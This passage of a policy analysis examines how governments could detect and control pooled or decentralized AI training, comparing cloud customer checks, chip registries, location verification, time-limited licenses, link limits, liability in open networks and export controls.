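Ball considers thresholds reasonable for a limited purpose, such as getting the largest AI companies to discuss their safety plans with the government, but he objects to basing lasting and costly regulation on them. He argues that methods keep improving, which is a stronger reason to doubt thresholds than pooling is, since it applies even to developers who report honestly. Existing laws partly address this problem, because California must review its definitions every year and the European Commission can change its threshold or designate models below it.

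How much pooling matters depends on what the threshold is for. A disclosure law like California's can miss a small pooled run and still give the government information about the largest developers. A ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty has to work against everyone, because a single hidden run could produce the model the ban is meant to prevent. The treaty therefore needs registration of small clusters, chip tracking and inspections, while California's law can work without them for now.

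## Which controls on chips and cloud services would help, and at what cost?

Shared records between cloud providers would help most against a developer who rents chips, and a chip registry against one who buys them. Neither would do much against stolen computing power or an open network whose members legally own their machines. Most of the technical controls would have to be built into new chips, so for years they would not cover chips already in use.

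| Measure | Hidden developer | Open network | Stolen access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and shared cloud records | Yes, if it rents chips | Only contributors who rent | Usage records may help | US rule covers some foreign customers |
| Chip registry | Yes, for registered chips | Identifies owners | No | Proposal |
| Location checks | Mainly smuggled chips | Very little | No | Nvidia tool in use, US bill pending |
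| Time-limited licenses | Yes, on new chips | Possibly, on new chips | Very little | Needs years of development |
| Limits on links between chips | Only if very strict | Only if very strict | Only if very strict | Mostly speculative |

### Seeing a divided workload whole

Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should have legal obligations because of this position. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers identify their large customers, much as banks do. Under their scheme, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, a provider counts each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

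Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run that size takes about 7 million chip-hours. If every provider raised a warning at a tenth of that, a developer could split the work equally among 20 providers, use 350,000 chip-hours at each, and set off no warning. A shared record would show all 7 million if someone could tell that the 20 accounts had the same owner.

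*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) outlines a detection system. Cloud providers check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. The central body looks for jobs that continue training from another job's partly trained weights, and for jobs that run at the same time and exchange updates. It also has to recognize training that customers disguise as other work.

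Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting a hidden training run is probably feasible, assuming that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They would consider it safe enough if detection forced a developer to take three years or more, even if it didn't make a hidden run impossible, because the model would be out of date by then.

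The assumption about providers fits pooled runs poorly, because a pooled run doesn't need a provider large enough to host all of it. Copenhagen Economics (2025) reports that more than 100 providers sell computing power for generative AI and that buyers often use several. Few of these providers could host a whole frontier run. But a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s, and if these were split evenly among 100 providers, each would supply about 29 chips, which fit in four ordinary servers. A reporting threshold low enough to include orders this small would also cover many universities and small companies.

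Seferis and Fist reply that the exact number of providers doesn't matter. A central body could indeed collect reports from 100 companies, but it would have to sort through far more reports of innocent work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of other work, 10,000 ordinary jobs would produce 500 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to fool it, and its accuracy falls when a training run is spread across providers.

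### What became of the American rules

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could lead to the training of certain large AI models. The rule didn't require checks on American customers, so it would have missed a domestic developer who split a training run.

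The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal did not coherently define the services it covered and gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would involve, and that the department had ignored what providers can realistically learn about their customers. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the part of the rule about AI training.

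A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents it as a way to stop restricted customers from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

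Over 100 days at 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Four data centers at that limit could together pass 10²⁵ FLOP, before any losses from pooling. The rule partly addresses this by counting together "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether data centers owned by four unrelated companies would count as linked if one customer trained one model across them. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify this.

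The rule also creates some of the records recommended in earlier proposals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters must keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. These records pass between sellers and data centers to enforce export controls, so they don't give a regulator a running total for each customer.

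The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power to regulate this. The government's best answer is that the rule attaches conditions to chips already subject to export controls. The bill would remove the doubt, but it had not become law by early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

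### Privacy, and who would escape

The loss of privacy depends on what data the checks require. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees serious constitutional problems if the government demands access to encrypted user data or makes providers build a way to decrypt it. She compares this to the long dispute over encryption backdoors. Defenders of cloud monitoring reply that it requires only billing records and technical measurements, such as chip use and traffic volume, most of which providers already collect.

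That answers the strongest form of the objection, but a shared record would still show how much computing a company buys and when it starts a large project, which its competitors would like to know. Replacing names with identifiers gives limited protection when only a few customers are that large. A central file would also be valuable to hackers and to any government that wanted to watch researchers it disliked.

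Customers can avoid the system by using providers in countries that don't take part, or by using their own chips. Identity checks also fail when somebody steals an account, because the provider has already checked the real owner. The provider may still notice a sudden jump in use.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

A registry would give every advanced chip an identification number and record each owner from the factory to the scrapyard. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a government could start with a short list of manufacturers. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against pooled training, which needs more chips than a centralized run to get the same result.

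The main weakness is older chips. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate are untraceable make up about 5% of all those produced. If every new chip were registered and world capacity kept growing 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, the untraceable ones would provide less than 1% of the world's AI computing power within two years. But the $31 million run needs only 544 chips. Rahman also warns that a developer can mix old, unregistered chips with newer ones, and his simulator often selects the A100, a model from 2020.

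Location checks are meant to show that a registered chip has stayed where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that it can answer only with its own secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t sets a maximum distance d:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Timing a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because signals can't travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since congestion could also cause the delay. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check fails if somebody extracts the chip's key.

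*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the location check would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The result would be rough, because each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance. The delays for two sites 10 kilometers apart differ by at most 0.07 milliseconds, which ordinary variations in internet traffic would hide. The check could therefore show that chips have left the country, but not that their owner has divided them among 34 buildings in one city.

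Rahman is more optimistic. He expects location checks to let a regulator find the nodes, but that would take much greater precision than signal delay normally provides. He also expects the authorities to notice if many chips go silent. That might expose a very large run, but the authorities could easily put 544 silent chips among millions down to faults or storage.

Foreign buyers may object to a chip that reports to an American company or government. The location check's lack of precision makes it less useful against pooling but more acceptable to these buyers, because it can confirm a chip's general area without revealing the exact site.

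### Location checks in practice

Nvidia has started to require checks without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it told newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and signal delay to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections and that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is around half a percent of the AI chips produced so far. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

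The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information that chips have reached restricted users, according to Asianet Newsable.

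The Standard reports that in early December 2026 the bill had not yet become law and was one of several chip proposals that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defense bill. The text introduced in 2025 applies to exports, so it would not affect a developer who bought chips in the United States and kept them there.

### Licenses that expire and limits on fast links

A chip with a time-limited license would need regular permission to keep working normally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. With expired licenses, the 544 chips in the $31 million run would take about 200 years to do 740 days of training. A license could also allow a set number of operations and stop the chip once it has used them.

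Licenses apply to each chip separately, so in principle they could stop even an open network that nobody controls. The licensing authority would still have to know which chips had joined. Licenses would be less effective against hijacking, because a hijacked chip would keep working under its owner's license until somebody noticed.

Other countries have a strong reason to refuse such chips, because whoever issues the licenses could disable their computers in a dispute. One possible safeguard is to require several governments to agree before a chip stops working, but nobody has designed this in detail.

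Licenses might also arrive too late to control today's dangerous abilities, though they could still restrict the largest runs of the 2030s. The same paper cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread adoption. If work began now, the mechanism would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, better methods would have cut the compute needed for a given ability about 400-fold by mid-2032. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take about 2.4 × 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in under 100 days.

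Another proposal would let chips communicate at high speed only with an approved group of neighbors. Rahman writes that this would directly block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, but it would do so only if the speed limit outside the group were low enough. One American proposal set the limit at one gigabyte (8,000 megabits) a second, while the $31 million run needs only 100 megabits a second between sites. A limit of 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of the run about 90-fold, but it would be 800 times stricter than the American proposal and would interfere with much ordinary work.

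Link limits are more practical for declared data centers, the case that Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied. Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology there, though inspectors would need physical access.

### Why most existing chips would be missed

Rahman says that most of these mechanisms, such as licenses and link limits, don't exist on current hardware and that manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware, the basic software that controls it. The controls won't cover today's chips that lack these mechanisms, and those chips will matter for as long as they remain useful.

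Some controls could work on existing chips. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could support location checks. Scher and Thiergart also describe a tamper-resistant processor that could monitor a chip from outside. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Both approaches require someone to install software or equipment. Cloud companies may agree to do so to keep their chip supplier, but a developer with unregistered chips at a secret site has no reason to.

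Legal duties can cover old hardware more easily. The November export rule, for example, applies to chips already installed abroad if the data center starts using them for restricted customers. But the authorities still have to find out about the change.

### Who could be held responsible in an open network?

A law could place duties on whoever coordinates an open training run, writes its software, pays the contributors or hosts the weights. The restarted Bittensor subnets are a useful test for such a law because they have run without a central operator since Covenant AI left.

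**The coordinator** is the obvious party to hold responsible when there is one, as with Pluralis. On the restarted subnets, the nearest equivalent may be a leading validator. Regulators could look at who controls the run rather than how the network describes itself. But if duties fall only on coordinators, developers have a reason to design networks that don't need a coordinator.

**The software's developers** are often known, but participants can keep using code that is already public, as they did after Covenant AI's departure. Legal action against the software can be difficult, and the software also has ordinary uses, but its developers may still be liable for what they do. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that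 run automatically and that nobody can change. In 2025 a jury convicted one of the program's developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but failed to agree on two other charges.

**Payments** offer a better point of control in some networks. Bittensor's contributors earn tokens, but someone who rents eight B200s for $96,000 probably has to pay in ordinary money. Governments can regulate the exchanges that convert tokens into dollars, and those exchanges could refuse to convert tokens earned from a banned run if the authorities identified it in time. This would not stop volunteers who want no payment.

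**Services that host model weights** could refuse to store or distribute a dangerous model. This could also hinder training, because new machines need a recent copy of the model before they can join. But a 72-billion-parameter model takes up only about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so participants can store it themselves and share it directly.

A true peer-to-peer network would weaken all four options. Duties on large contributors might still work if the authorities could identify who owns the chips, but that would again require a registry.

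### Would controlling AI mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that AI depends on data, computing power, networks and software, as many other digital services do, so governments can't regulate it as a separate technology. He examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control over all four, and so over distributed computing in general. He would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

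Pooling strengthens Mueller's argument. If a thousand small machines can do the work of a data center, a government that wants to prevent every dangerous model has to monitor small machines. It might then need a registry of chips, limits on connections and duties on people who write software. These measures would cover three of his four elements.

The possibility of pooling small sources of compute is a weaker argument against rules for large training runs. Such runs still need specialized chips that come from a few factories and mostly belong to a few companies, so a registry could leave out phones, laptops and most gaming cards. It is a stronger argument against trying to control post-training or the use of open-weight models, because 14 Macs can help with post-training and eight desktop computers can run a strong open-weight model.

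Regulating how AI is used also has limits. Rules for AI in hiring or medicine can work because employers and hospitals are easy to find. Someone trying to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law, so another ban would add little. To keep that person from getting the tool, the authorities have to act earlier.

### What tight control would give up

Kryś and colleagues list several benefits of decentralized AI. Collectively owned models could reduce dependence on a few companies, which they think might guard against economic and political disempowerment. Training could use private data that its owners won't hand over, and the resulting models could suit local needs better. Countries could also work on a model together while each kept its data at home.

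The case for private data has the most experimental support, because FlexOlmo combined separately trained parts without much loss of quality. Whether pooling spreads power is less clear, because a project can distribute the work widely and still leave the important decisions with a few people. Pluralis supplied more than half of the compute for its main run and decided who could join, and Covenant AI left Bittensor, complaining that one person controlled it.

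Lower cost is the least certain benefit of pooling, because pooling costs more than central training when the developer has to buy the chips. Pooling could still be cheap for people who already own hardware that would otherwise sit idle. A registration rule that exempted small owners would preserve most of that benefit, but strict limits on connections or software would put it at risk.

### Export controls and stronger defenses

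Kryś and colleagues don't think pooled training makes export controls obsolete, because it doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They suggest that export rules should also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside each node, because pooled training still depends on both.

This argument is convincing for a country that wants to compete at the frontier, where a shortage of hundreds of thousands of chips matters. It is much less convincing for a run that uses 544 chips, because smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands into China. Export controls also don't restrict developers in countries that can buy chips freely.

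The alternative is to accept that some dangerous abilities will spread and prepare for them. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, health agencies can detect outbreaks sooner, and software makers can fix flaws faster. Kryś and colleagues support more research on such resilience. These measures protect people whether the attacker used a pooled model, a stolen one or no AI at all. But they are expensive, and some attacks may remain easier to carry out than to stop.

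Controls can support defenses if they allow more time to prepare them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that governments should use the period between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widespread to prepare for it. That period now depends more on open-weight releases than on pooled training, since the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Strict controls on pooling would do little to lengthen that period unless companies also stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models.
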